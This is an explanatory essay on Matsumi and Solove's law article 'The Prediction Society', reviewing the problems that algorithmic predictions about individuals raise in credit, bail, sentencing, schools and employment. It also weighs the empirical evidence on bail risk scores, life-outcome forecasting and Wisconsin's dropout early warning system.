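# Matsumi and Solove's "The Prediction Society": algorithmic forecasts about individuals and the law

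## The article and the four problems it finds in predictions about people

*The Prediction Society: AI and the Problems of Forecasting the Future*, a 2025 article in the University of Illinois Law Review by the legal scholars Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove, examines algorithmic predictions about individuals. Algorithms use patterns in data about many people to predict what one person will do or what will happen to that person. Lenders use these predictions to choose borrowers, and judges consult them before sentencing. Matsumi and Solove argue that such predictions raise problems that other conclusions drawn from personal data do not, and that privacy law has few tools for dealing with these problems.

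The idea for the article predates the current wave of AI. On the blog of his training company, TeachPrivacy, Solove traces it to 2011, when Matsumi was his student at George Washington University and wrote a thesis on predictive technologies under his supervision. Solove calls Matsumi the "driving force" and describes his own role as supporting. Matsumi came to law from computing. He started out as a web programmer and security consultant, according to the biographical note in *Prof. Mireille Hildebrandt reviews The Prediction Society*, published by LSTS, the research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel that he later joined as a doctoral researcher. Matsumi's first long treatment of the subject, *Predictions and Privacy*, appeared in the Cumberland Law Review's 2017–18 volume and already contains the distinction on which the joint article rests.

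Matsumi and Solove's draft of *The Prediction Society* is dated 19 May 2023 and has "Algorithms" in the subtitle where the published version has "AI". They discussed it that year at the Privacy Law Scholars Conference. For the published version, they kept their definitions of the four problems but softened their criticism of the law, changing "Privacy law fails to address algorithmic predictions" to a statement that privacy and data protection law do not address them adequately. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal theorist who co-directs LSTS, reviewed the draft for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship. She thought that most of its points "have been made before", some by her, and valued it chiefly for opening the conversation in the United States.

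### From old records to a decision

Suppose a lender has records of 50,000 old loans. Each record shows what the lender knew about the borrower at the time (income, debts, years in the job, missed payments) and whether the borrower defaulted within two years. A program searches the records for combinations of traits that went together with default and stores the result as a formula. When a new applicant applies, the lender enters her details into the formula and gets a risk score, say 18 percent. If the formula is calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies, about 18 of every 100 people with her score will default within two years.

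The lender still has to choose a cut-off. If it sets the cut-off at 15 percent, the applicant is classed as "high risk" and gets no loan. At 20 percent she gets the loan, although nothing about her or the formula has changed. Of every 100 people the lender turns away at her score, about 82 would have repaid. Those 82 are false positives, people wrongly predicted to default.

People also make choices earlier in the process, such as which outcome the formula should forecast and which records count. In a survey of AI and privacy law, Solove (2025) cites the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's point that the input data for tools that score the risk of reoffending depend on policy questions about whom society should regard as a risk and how much risk it will tolerate. He adds that the procedure makes sense only if we assume that what happened in the past will happen again and that people who are alike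 in some respects are likely to be alike in others.

The second assumption was at issue in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case involving a defendant named Loomis. COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk of reoffending, had rated him high risk. He argued that the trial court had violated his right to due process by using a score based on other people's histories. The Supreme Court ruled against him, pointing out that the trial judge had been free to depart from the score.

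Matsumi and Solove survey five fields: criminal justice, credit, employment, education and insurance. Hildebrandt's review gives examples from each. Credit scores now affect who gets housing and insurance as well as loans. Courts consult risk scores when deciding on bail and probation, and police use similar methods to decide whom to suspect. Employers score applicants and monitor staff, and schools run "early warning systems" for pupils who may fail. Actuarial methods began in insurance, where insurers could move towards premiums that look personal but are based on the statistical group each customer seems to fit.

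### Why the future is different

An inference is any conclusion about a person's past, present or future that someone draws from data. Solove recounts a famous example about the present, in which the retailer Target inferred which customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls. A father complained that his teenage daughter was receiving advertisements for baby goods, then learned that she was pregnant. Target's inference was intrusive, but it was already true or false when Target made it, and the daughter could know whether it was true.

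Matsumi's earlier article, *Predictions and Privacy*, calls a guess about whether you are married "vested", because the fact exists and you know it or have reasonable means of finding out. It calls a guess about whether you will divorce within two years "unvested", because there is no fact yet for anyone to know. That article counts both as predictions. "The Prediction Society" uses the word only for the second kind and treats predictions as a special class of inference.

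The distinction depends on whether the fact already exists, not on how confident the guess is. A data broker might be 60 percent sure that a customer is married and 95 percent sure that the marriage will last another two years. The broker could check the first guess against a marriage certificate, but has nothing to check the second against. Matsumi concluded that lawmakers can require companies to get a fact right once it has vested, but may have to rely on procedural rules before then. The distinction explains why a person facing a forecast is in an odd position, though one may doubt that timing should matter so much. The four problems are attempts to describe what is odd about that position.

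### The fossilization problem

Matsumi and Solove's first objection is that predictions reinforce the patterns in past data and can entrench old bias and inequality. In a later post on TeachPrivacy, Solove writes that predictions project facts from the past into the future and make it harder for people to escape those facts.

Suppose a student fails half her courses in a year when her father is seriously ill and she works nights to cover the rent. Her father recovers and she quits the job. Her university's early warning system has records of her grades and missed classes, and it rates her at high risk of dropping out. Because of this score, an adviser steers her away from the degree she wants, or a committee gives her scholarship to someone else. The score may be sound for the group, since students with a year like hers probably do drop out more often. But the reasons for her bad year are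 gone, and the formula can't take that into account. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, attribute this kind of loss to quantification. Quoting one of Solove's earlier books, they write that databases tend to hold "the brute facts of what we do without the reasons".

A university could improve the forecast by adding a field for illness in the family, but the forecast would still rest on how earlier students behaved. A student's decision to work harder doesn't appear in the data until she has had a chance to act on it, and she may lose that chance because of her score. In another TeachPrivacy post, Solove quotes the article's claim that algorithms "are not adept at handling unexpected human swerves" and treat them as noise.

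The same thing happens to whole groups. Solove's survey describes how Amazon tried to build a hiring tool for technical jobs from a decade of its own hiring data. The company had mostly hired men, so the tool favoured men. Discrimination has also pushed up arrest and conviction rates among black Americans, so a formula built on criminal records gives black defendants higher scores for reoffending, which can lead to longer sentences.

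### The unfalsifiability problem

A person can usually challenge a false statement in her file, for example by showing the bank that a missed payment belonged to somebody with the same name. But if the file contains a forecast that she will default within two years, Matsumi and Solove argue that she cannot challenge it as false, because it is unverifiable until the two years are up. She can contest the facts that went into the forecast, but once those are correct, the forecast stands.

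A loan applicant who is predicted to miss payments on her bills over the next two years can't prove the prediction wrong until those years have passed. By then, the lender has long since turned her down and someone else has bought the house. Some forecasts have no end date. Solove gives the example of a prediction that someone will commit a crime at some point in the future, which can be proved wrong only if the person dies without having committed one.

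Predictions are even harder to disprove when they are probabilistic. The applicant's score of 18 percent means that 18 in 100 people like her default. If she gets a loan elsewhere and repays it in full, the score could still be correct, because it implies that the other 82 do not default. An auditor with thousands of cases can show that a formula is badly calibrated, but a borrower cannot show this from her own case alone. In her Jotwell review, Hildebrandt considers this probabilistic character the central difficulty.

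Matsumi and Solove write that predictions "often" raise this problem. The qualification matters because a forecast about a definite event within a few months can be checked to some extent once those months have passed, but the next problem prevents even that check.

### The preemptive intervention problem

Organisations usually forecast in order to act, and the action can destroy the evidence of whether the forecast was right. For example, according to GovInsider's *Singapore trials AI to predict bus crashes*, the Japanese company NEC ran a trial with the Singapore bus operator SMRT to predict which drivers would cause an accident in the next three months or so. The aim was to send risky drivers for training before anything happened. NEC used data on how the buses were moving, and two data scientists observed the drivers' behaviour. *Driver Profiling System*, NEC's description of its product,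 lists the data it uses as sensor readings of speed, harsh braking and abrupt lane changes, together with information about the fleet and each driver's experience.

A driver flagged by such a system might complete the training and then drive for three months without an accident. His clean record can't show whether the forecast was right and the training prevented an accident, or whether he was never going to have one. If he had crashed, his managers could have taken that as confirmation of the forecast, so nothing that happened in those three months could have proved it wrong.

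A statistician would suggest a control group, which would help up to a point. Suppose the company flags 200 drivers, randomly assigns 100 of them to training, and leaves the other 100 to drive as before. If 20 of the untrained drivers and only 10 of the trained ones have accidents within three months, the company has learned that training halves the accident rate among flagged drivers. If it also knows that unflagged drivers have accidents at a rate of 3 in 100, it has learned that the flag identifies more dangerous drivers.

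Our driver is one of the 90 who took the training and had no accident. Judging by the untrained group, about 80 of those 90 would have had no accident anyway, and about 10 avoided one because of the training. Nobody can tell which group he belongs to. If the flag stays in his file and his manager passes him over for a better route, he can't use the trial to argue his case, because it measured the effect of the programme and can't show whether he would have had an accident without it. Only the results for the untrained drivers tested the forecast at all, and those drivers had to face the risk of an accident without the training.

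Companies will not always have a control group, either. NEC explains that before the new system, operators gave simulator training to drivers who had caused accidents and to others picked at random. Random selection is crude, but it lets an operator compare trained drivers with similar untrained ones. When operators use the forecast to choose whom to train, the trained drivers are riskier by design, so an operator can no longer simply compare them with the untrained ones.

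A few days on a simulator do a driver little harm, but the problem grows with the severity of the response. If a court detains a defendant because a score suggests he will flee, no one can learn whether he would have fled. Few judges would want to release high-scoring defendants at random to find out how many would come back.

### The self-fulfilling prophecy problem

Matsumi and Solove's fourth problem concerns predictions that "actively shape the future they aim to forecast". The applicant whom the lender refused at 18 percent cannot default on a loan she never received, so for that loan hers is a case of preemptive intervention. But she needs a car to get to work. She borrows from a lender that charges three times the interest, falls behind, and the missed payments go into her credit file. The next bank's formula puts her risk of default at 30 percent. When the banks rebuild their formulas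 a few years later, their data include her as one more person with her sort of income and job who did not pay. Her record now seems to justify the first refusal, even though that refusal helped to produce it.

The first lender has a separate problem in its own data, which contains no repayment history for the people it refused. If the formula overestimated the risk of people like her, the ones who would have repaid are missing from the records that could have corrected it. The error then goes unnoticed, even though the forecast has not come true.

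Solove's example from policing shows a third way a forecast can fulfill itself. If a forecast marks people with certain characteristics as likely criminals, police watch them more closely and arrest more of them, whether or not they commit more crimes than anyone else. The forecast is then accurate about arrests, and the next formula is trained on arrest data. Hildebrandt connects the problem with an old principle of sociology, the Thomas theorem, which holds that situations people define as real become real in their consequences.

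The loop is not inevitable. The bus driver's employer responded to the forecast with help, so the forecast, if it had any effect, made the predicted outcome less likely. The applicant's lender, by contrast, withheld something she needed. Whether a prediction makes its outcome more or less likely depends a good deal on what the organisation does with it, and the size of the effect has to be measured.

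### The prediction society

A larger claim about power underlies the four problems. Matsumi and Solove call a society a "prediction society" when individuals are less and less able to author their own future, while the organisations that develop and use predictive systems gain power to shape it. Solove's posts on TeachPrivacy quote the article's bluntest statement of this claim, which describes algorithmic predictions as "power dressed up with math".

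The power comes partly from control over the decision and partly from scale. The lender picks the outcome to forecast, owns the records, sets the cut-off, and acts before the applicant has done anything. A prejudiced loan officer affects only their own customers, who can try another bank. Solove points out in his survey that bias among individuals, even many of them, breaks down when a few people start to decide differently, whereas an automated system can apply the same bias everywhere at once. If every bank in town buys its scores from the same company, customers can't avoid that bias by switching banks.

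All of this can happen even when the predictions are bad. A lender that refuses everyone above 15 percent determines who gets a loan even if its formula is worthless, as long as the staff follow it. Hildebrandt noticed that the draft begins by distinguishing prophecy, which rests on superstition, from forecasting, which rests on calculation, and she approved of how this distinction breaks down as the argument goes on.

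As a description of society, the claim is one of degree. Matsumi and Solove support it with examples from their five fields, not with a count of how many decisions depend on a score or how often officials overrule one. Its force also doesn't depend entirely on showing that predictions left someone worse off. Hildebrandt praised the draft for looking past individual harm to the way predictions change what people are able to do. On that view, the applicant who scores 9 percent and gets her loan also lives in the prediction society. She got it because a formula grouped her with people who had repaid theirs, and it may put her in a different group next year.

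## Whether accurate predictions would be acceptable, and whether they are a separate problem

Defenders of prediction point out that without formulas, people decide who gets a loan, a job or release before trial, and that people often decide badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the evidence on judges in *Man and Machine*. In experiments with invented cases, arbitrary starting numbers and the wording of a question shifted judges' rulings. Asylum judges reach very different results even when they receive cases at random. Judges say they weigh many factors when they set bail, but in one experiment a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of three in four participants.

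### Judges and formulas on bail

The best-known evidence for formulas comes from bail cases in New York City. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a program on past cases and estimated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. Bail suited this study because the law allowed these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would misbehave before trial. A judge passing sentence also considers what the offender deserves, so a sentence that seems to misjudge the offender's risk may instead reflect what the judge thought was deserved.

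Nobody could observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that cases reached judges at random and some judges were much more lenient than others. Many defendants jailed by a strict judge therefore resembled people a lenient judge had released, so the researchers could use the behaviour of those released to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done. For defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

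The program's choices would have cut crime (here, mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with the same amount of crime. Racial disparities could have fallen at the same time. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 percent. They tended to be too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk defendants facing serious ones. Even a formula trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' conclusion that judges treat noise as signal.

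All of this happened in a simulation, whereas in a courtroom a judge sees the score and then decides as he or she thinks best. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested that arrangement in Dane County, Wisconsin, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which computes risk from a person's age and criminal history. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, they randomized whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation before deciding between cash bail and release on a signature.

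Seeing the PSA's recommendation had a small effect on the judge, whose agreement with it rose from about 70 to about 76 percent of cases. But the judge became no better at telling who would cause trouble if released. Following the PSA every time would have produced more false positives, because it would have demanded cash from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. The trial doesn't refute Kleinberg and colleagues, since these are interim results and the PSA is a much cruder formula than the one in the New York study. It does suggest that giving a judge a score isn't enough to produce the gains they found. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that such tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

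A second trial, in Utah, gives defenders slightly more support. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in four counties where judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. These judges were far harsher than the PSA. They released 18 percent of people without cash bail when they had no recommendation and 24 percent when they had one. In Dane County, the PSA had been harsher than the judge. Whether a score increases or reduces jailing seems to depend heavily on the court that receives it.

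Imai and colleagues also raise a problem that greater accuracy would not solve. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if the court imposes no bail, but the judge needs to know what difference bail would make. Bail prevents a crime only if the defendant would offend without it but not with it. It can also lead to one, for instance if a defendant loses his job while in jail and turns to theft. Two defendants with the same perfectly calibrated score may respond differently to bail, and the judge can't tell from the score whose behavior bail would change.

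### Punishment for something that has not happened

Matsumi and Solove's main reply to the defenders does not depend on whether predictions are accurate. Their example is *Minority Report*, Steven Spielberg's 2002 film of a Philip K. Dick story, in which psychics foresee murders and the police arrest the would-be killers beforehand. In a passage of the article that Solove quotes on TeachPrivacy, he and Matsumi call such forecasts "far more accurate than a criminal trial might be". They still consider the punishment wrong because the people punished have done nothing yet.

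The film is an awkward test of this principle because, as Solove explains, the psychics see the act but not the state of mind behind it. Anderton decides not to kill the man, but the two struggle and the gun goes off. The man dies as foreseen, but Anderton lacked the intent that murder requires, so a defender of prediction could say that the film only condemns an incomplete forecast. A proper test would need psychics who also see intentions. Most people would probably still object to imprisoning someone for a murder that nobody has committed, though many would want the police to visit that person. The principle rules out punishment more clearly than it rules out prevention, and courts justify pretrial detention as prevention.

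Sentencing is a stronger example for Matsumi and Solove, because a sentence is undeniably a punishment. Solove therefore returns to *State v. Loomis*. Loomis claimed a right to an individualised sentence, but Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed the use of his COMPAS score because the trial judge made the final decision. Solove finds the case worse than *Minority Report*. The psychics in the film had a vision of Anderton himself, whereas COMPAS relies on data about strangers, so courts, he writes, "punish people based on crimes that other people have committed".

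A defender could answer that an experienced judge who looks at a long criminal record also draws on what other offenders went on to do. The court's trust in discretion also has some support from Dane County, in the same state, where the judge who saw the PSA still went against it in about a quarter of cases. But the court's defence of scores fits badly with the one from New York, because the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues estimated depend on judges following the score. Discretion also doesn't fully answer Loomis's objection, because any extra time the score added to his sentence rested on other people's histories.

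### What an 80 percent accurate forecast tells an employer

Matsumi and Solove concede more about predictions made outside the criminal courts. Their 2023 draft imagines a program that predicts which of 100 million people will commit theft and is right about 80 percent of them. It wrongly flags 10 million honest people and misses 10 million future thieves. They remark that an employer would be foolish to ignore the flag.

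The example leaves out how many of the 100 million people will steal, and the share of flags that are correct depends on that number. If 20 million will steal, the program catches 10 million of them and misses the other 10 million. It also flags 10 million honest people, so only half of the 20 million people it flags will steal. For 80 percent of the flags to be correct, 50 million people, half the population, would have to be future thieves. The program would then catch 40 million of them and wrongly flag 10 million others.

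| Future thieves among 100 million | People flagged | Thieves among the flagged | Thieves among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 11 million | 9% | 11% |
| 20 million | 20 million | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50 million | 50 million | 80% | 20% |

In all three rows, the program is correct for 80 percent of people. In the middle row, a program that flagged nobody would be correct just as often, because 80 million people never steal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly warn that if fewer than 5 percent of people reoffend, a model that predicts nobody will reoffend is correct more than 95 percent of the time.

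The remark in "The Prediction Society" about the employer holds in a weaker form. With 20 million thieves, a flagged applicant is four times as likely to steal as an unflagged one, and a shop with plenty of applicants loses little by rejecting those who are flagged. But it turns away one honest person for every thief, which is much worse than "80 percent accurate" suggests. With 11 million thieves, the shop would do better to ignore the flag, because flagged applicants are slightly less likely to steal than the rest. Even when the flag is useful to the shop, it can be ruinous for an honest applicant, because every other shop can make the same calculation and refuse her too.

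### The case for giving up most predictions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), doubt that better programs will help. Solove quotes their view that accurately predicting people's social behaviour "is not a solvable technology problem". *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), which they wrote with Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas, examines eight applications, including COMPAS. It argues that such systems often measure the wrong thing (arrests instead of crimes, for example), that even good forecasts need not lead to good decisions, and that people have few ways to contest the results. It concludes that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

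Some of the evidence on accuracy comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. Hundreds of researchers received survey data on more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance, the household's material hardship, eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job and had taken job training. The organisers scored entries by R², which is 0 for a forecast no better than giving everyone the average and 1 for a perfect one. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They barely improved on a simple formula that used four variables chosen by a specialist.

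The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, including Salganik, therefore used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026), training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, such as household income (0.53) and whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63). But the elaborate models seldom did much better than a formula that used only one variable, and the median gain in R² was 0.01.

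*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a test under better conditions, which bears on the possible objection that a few thousand families are too few and that a state or a large bank knows far more. In a Dutch competition, 147 researchers tried to predict which adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. They started with a survey of about 1,400 people, and some went on to use government registers covering about 6 million. The best register model found 64 percent of the people who had a child, and 55 percent of the people it picked did have one. The best survey model found 66 percent, and 91 percent of its picks were right. The models were tested on somewhat different groups, but the register model still did worse when Sivak and colleagues ran both on the same people.

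Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, train a large language model on life histories because older methods may fail by discarding the order of events. But in the Dutch competition, a language model and another system designed to use that order did slightly worse than an established method. Adding more records to the registers beyond about 100,000 people hardly helped either. Some of the remaining error is due to chance, since two couples who are alike in every recorded way may conceive at different times. Sivak and colleagues simulated this chance and found that it limits any forecast, but that the best models were still well short of the limit, so the result doesn't prove that the task is impossible.

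The survey did so well largely because it asked people whether they intended to have children, which was the most useful information in the Dutch data. This lends support to the legal scholar Katrina Geddes's objection, which Solove quotes, that AI predictions ignore "the input of the underlying individual". A bail court could not use this method as easily, because almost every defendant will promise to come back.

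Geddes also argues that algorithmic prediction in sentencing would punish a person for "membership of a statistical group" even if the forecasts were accurate. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, author of *Prophecy* (2026), questions whether predictions are descriptions at all. She calls them "veiled prescriptive assertions", meaning instructions about how to act that look like statements of fact. On this view, a bank that labels an applicant "high risk" has already told its staff what to do with her.

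Poor accuracy is a better argument against using predictions to refuse people things than against using them to offer help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), by Liu, Raji and a large group that includes Narayanan, Kapoor and Salganik, cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used data to guide their work with students. Graduation rates rose by 7 percentage points. But systems meant to help can also fail. The paper also cites a widely used hospital warning system that missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 percent of all patients. Giving up formulas does not end the sorting of people, however. Offices that hand out housing vouchers, for example, have relied on priority categories that reflect old ideas about which poor people deserve help.

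Matsumi and Solove share much of this criticism, but their article also asks what laws on prediction should consider, which assumes that some predictions will continue. Solove goes further in his own posts. On TeachPrivacy, he writes that algorithmic predictions "should be significantly curtailed", and in his essay on *Minority Report* he says that he, Matsumi and others think most uses should stop. Technical progress threatens their case less than it threatens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about accuracy. A program that forecast crime well would disprove that claim, but the objection to punishing people for future crimes would remain.

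### Whether the future is a special case

A reader could accept all these objections and still doubt that predictions need a category of their own. Hildebrandt complained on Jotwell that most of the paper's points were old. She had already warned in her own book about "scaling the past while freezing the future", which closely resembles the fossilization problem. She links preemptive intervention to the Goodhart effect, in which a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. But she does not deny that the timing matters, and she agrees with Matsumi and Solove that the law has to address more than privacy.

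Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt offer a more serious challenge in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They would require organisations to justify high-risk inferences in advance by showing that the data are an acceptable basis for the conclusion, the conclusion is relevant to the decision and the method is reliable. Being hard to verify is one factor that can make an inference high-risk in their scheme, and they treat predictions and opinions alike in this respect.

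Opinions about the present can be as hard to refute as forecasts. Suppose a hiring program rates an applicant as unreliable. The rating describes what she is like today, but she can't get an official document proving that she is reliable, much as a borrower can't prove that she will repay. If the trouble with predictions is that people cannot disprove them, the law should perhaps focus on how easily someone can check a claim, rather than on whether it concerns the present or the future.

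In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, Solove (2026) argues that AI inferences undermine privacy law in two ways. People consent to the collection of the data listed in a privacy notice, but companies can infer much more from those data than the notice discloses. Many laws also give extra protection to sensitive data, such as health records, but AI can now infer sensitive information from ordinary data. Neither problem is specific to predictions about the future, because an inference about the present, such as a guess about someone's religion, can also raise both.

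The studies that Solove collects give some support to treating predictions about the future separately from inferences about the present. Researchers using Facebook likes correctly identified people's race 95 percent of the time and their political party 85 percent of the time, while researchers with nine years of detailed family records could predict a teenager's grades only poorly. The comparison is rough, because the Facebook results are percentages of correct answers and the grade predictions were scored by R², which measures something different. Present facts are not always easy to infer either, since the researchers using Facebook likes identified drug use correctly only 65 percent of the time.

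Guesses about the future are also hard to separate from guesses about the present. Matsumi and Solove concede in the draft that one can recast a guess about the present as a guess about the future. Target's guess that a customer is pregnant, for instance, is close to a guess that she will have a baby within nine months. If a law covered only forecasts, a lender could do the reverse and replace "will probably default" with "is a poor credit risk".

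Matsumi and Solove's best answer to the claim that predictions are not a separate problem is that acting on a prediction can change the outcome or prevent anyone from checking it. Target cannot make a customer pregnant by sending her coupons, but a lender can push a borrower towards default by refusing her an affordable loan. A court that jails a defendant makes it impossible to find out whether he would have returned. Rewording the forecast changes neither effect. A job applicant rated "unreliable" may face the same effects if her managers never trust her with anything and she stops trying. Although the rating is in the present tense, the managers use it to predict how she will behave. A law would cover her case if it applied to how organisations use an inference, but not if it depended only on the wording.

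## Whether predictions make themselves come true

It is hard to tell how often a prediction helps cause its own outcome. A lender's obvious check, comparing its scores with what borrowers later did, can miss this effect completely.

### How a score can confirm itself

In an invented example, a thousand borrowers are alike in every relevant way. Each repays with 90 percent probability at a low interest rate and 70 percent probability at a high one, because the larger payments leave less money to cover a bad month. The lender charges the low rate to anyone with a score of 90 and the high rate to anyone with a score of 70. The formula that produces the scores is worthless and in effect picks one of the two for each borrower by coin toss.

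About 500 people get a score of 90, and some 450 of them repay. The other 500 get a score of 70, and some 350 of them repay. Both scores match the repayment rates, so the formula is perfectly calibrated. People with high scores also repaid more often than people with low ones, as an auditor would expect from a good formula, but the interest rates produced the whole difference. About 100 people defaulted who would have repaid at the low rate. Calibration therefore doesn't prove that the formula can predict who will repay. To test that, the lender would have to offer the low rate to some of the people with a score of 70 and see how many repaid.

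Not every score confirms itself in this way. If a score of 80 brought the low rate, 90 percent would repay, and the score would be visibly too low. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people react to a published forecast and may prove it wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a program can still find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however forecasts influence outcomes. The program issues forecasts, compares them with the results and corrects the next ones. The proof assumes that a forecast can change the outcome but not the traits it is based on.

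Perdomo also shows that forecasts calibrated in this way can be of little use. In his example, a forecast of 50 percent or less makes an event one percentage point more likely than forecast, and a higher forecast makes it one point less likely, so no single forecast is exactly right. But if a forecaster switches at random between 50 percent and slightly above it, the forecasts will match how often the event happens almost perfectly, while doing no better than a forecast of 50 percent every time. A forecast of 0 or 100 percent would be wrong only once in a hundred cases, because the outcome would follow the forecast.

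A forecaster can thus become more accurate by steering people towards a predictable outcome, whether or not that outcome is good for them. Suppose the lender could also charge a rate so high that only 5 percent of borrowers would repay. If it cared only about accuracy, it would do best to charge everyone that rate and predict that they would all default.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a less artificial example, from medicine. It describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients expected to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours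 respond better to it. They then die even sooner than before, which widens the gap between them and patients with slow-growing tumours, so the model ranks patients at least as well as it did at the start.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result that could help expose such models. In a simplified setting, where doctors used to treat everyone alike, a model that is calibrated both before and after they start using it has made no difference to patients. Either the treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for people on whom it has no effect. The coin-tossing lender's formula would fail this test. If all its borrowers used to pay the low rate, the old records would show that 90 percent of people like those now scored at 70 repaid. But a lender that rebuilds its formula from recent loans may never look at the old records, and if it did, it could blame a recession for the drop. For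 this reason, van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial in which randomly chosen clinicians use the model and the others do not. They also warn against discarding a model because it has become less accurate, since a model that leads doctors to save high-risk patients will appear less accurate as a result.

### Red labels in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which the state's Department of Public Instruction launched in 2012, is one of the best-studied examples of such forecasting. It scored pupils in grades 6 to 9 from 0 to 100 on their chance of finishing high school on time. The formula used test scores, attendance, suspensions and changes of school, along with the school they attended and traits such as race, sex and family income.

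The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains how the state turned scores into labels. The cut-off was 78.5, with a margin of error of about 3 points for most pupils. If a pupil's score was below 78.5 even with the margin added, she was "high risk" and her name appeared in red on the school's list. If it was above 78.5 even with the margin subtracted, she was "low risk" and green. Everyone in between was yellow. About 11 percent of pupils were red each year.

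When DEWS predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*. It was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White ones. Part of the error comes from the cut-off. A pupil with a 70 percent chance of graduating gets a red label, so most red pupils could graduate even if every score were right. A teacher who sees "high risk" next to a name may not realise this. Educators told The Markup that they had received little training in how the state produced the scores.

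Pupils called the labels stigmatising and discouraging. But those who spoke to reporters were surprised to learn that DEWS existed, and two Black students, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, wrote in The Markup that they heard of it only when a reporter contacted them. A label a pupil has never seen can't discourage her directly, so any harm had to come through the adults who saw it. In Racine, middle schools once used DEWS to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. Being sent out could make a pupil miss lessons and become less likely to graduate, although the example alone doesn't show that this happened.

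Matsumi and Solove discuss DEWS together with an experiment on teachers' expectations. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), told teachers at a Californian elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid progress. In fact, they had picked about one pupil in five at random. By the end of the school year, these pupils had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates, mainly in the two youngest grades, and the false forecast was apparently the cause.

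Later reviewers were more cautious. Stephen Raudenbush (1984) compared 18 such experiments and found that giving teachers false information about pupils had little effect on the pupils' IQ scores if the teachers had already known them for more than about two weeks. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber (2005), reviewing 35 years of research in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, concluded that these prophecies do occur in classrooms but are usually small and may fade with time. They thought that teachers' expectations may predict results mostly because the expectations are accurate, but that self-fulfilling effects might be strong for pupils from stigmatised groups.

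These reviews weaken the general claim more than they weaken its application to Wisconsin. High school counsellors there used DEWS mainly to sort incoming ninth graders, whom they hardly knew, and false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic pupils. A label should be most likely to lower expectations under these conditions.

### What happened at the cut-off

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined about 215,000 pupils who had received a score in eighth grade. The scores predicted graduation well. Nearly 97 percent of the green pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the yellow ones and fewer than 70 percent of the red ones. In about four out of five pairings of a pupil who graduated with one who did not, the graduate had the higher score.

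However, the scores were badly calibrated and made pupils look less likely to graduate than they were, especially White pupils. Among pupils with an 80 percent chance of graduating, White pupils scored around 35 and others around 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would have helped White pupils before others who were just as likely to drop out. Black and Hispanic pupils still received more false alarms. This can happen because a group with a lower graduation rate has more pupils below the cut-off, including many who will graduate. Whether a false alarm harms a pupil depends on whether the school responds to the red label with tutoring or suspicion.

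We can't answer that question by checking how well the scores sort pupils, because the coin-tossing lender's scores also sorted borrowers well. Perdomo and colleagues therefore compared pupils just on either side of the line between yellow and red, who were practically the same except for their labels. If red labels led teachers to give up on pupils, the graduation rate should drop suddenly on the red side of the line. If the labels brought help, the rate should jump there, and the forecast would make itself less likely to come true, as the state intended.

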